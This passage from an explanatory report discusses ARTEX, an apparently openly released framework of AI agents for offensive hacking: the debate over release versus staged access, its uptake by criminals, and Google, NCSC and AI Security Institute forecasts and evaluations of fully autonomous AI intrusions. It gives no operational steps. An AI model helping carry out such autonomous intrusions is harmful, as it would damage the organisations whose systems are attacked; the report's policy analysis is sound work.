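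The main argument against release is that attackers can put a new tool to use sooner than defenders, even if defenders eventually benefit more. Criminals took up ARTEX within weeks, while a responsible company first has to agree on a scope, protect its live systems and find people to fix what the agents report. Release is also irreversible in practice, as the surviving forks showed.

Ease of use matters as well. The Cloud Security Alliance says these attacks "have been theoretically possible before" but that criminals are now carrying them out at scale. Google expects the "low barrier to entry" to keep such frameworks popular with criminals and governments. Autumn-27 published a ready-to-run tool, so users don't have to build one from a research paper.

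A limited first release to testers and security companies might have kept much of the benefit while giving other organisations time to prepare. Vetting would not have worked perfectly, since criminals obtained cracked copies of Cobalt Strike despite its maker's checks, and it would have excluded some of the small organisations that most need cheap testing. But even a few months' delay could have been useful, because system owners can fix most of the weaknesses ARTEX exploits. The case for delaying the next similar framework is weaker, because attackers now have several to choose from.

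### Google's forecasts

In July the NCSC predicted that attackers would "soon" be able to automate an entire intrusion, but gave no date. On 8 September Google said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. On 16 November it reported discovering exploit_agent and forecast sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks between mid-February and mid-May 2027.

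Google's forecast period has not yet begun, so its prediction can't be judged yet. The most relevant development since the forecast came on 1 December, when NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The test takes place on a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way through.

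The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours. The agents in real ARTEX attacks had mostly exploited simple mistakes, but this result makes the "sophisticated" part of Google's forecast more believable. A criminal would still need access to a model that good, and the operators Check Point studied mostly used cheaper ones.

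Google predicted that attacks would become stealthier but did not say when. Nine days later, Microsoft's analysis found that ARTEX still did nothing by default to hide its activity.
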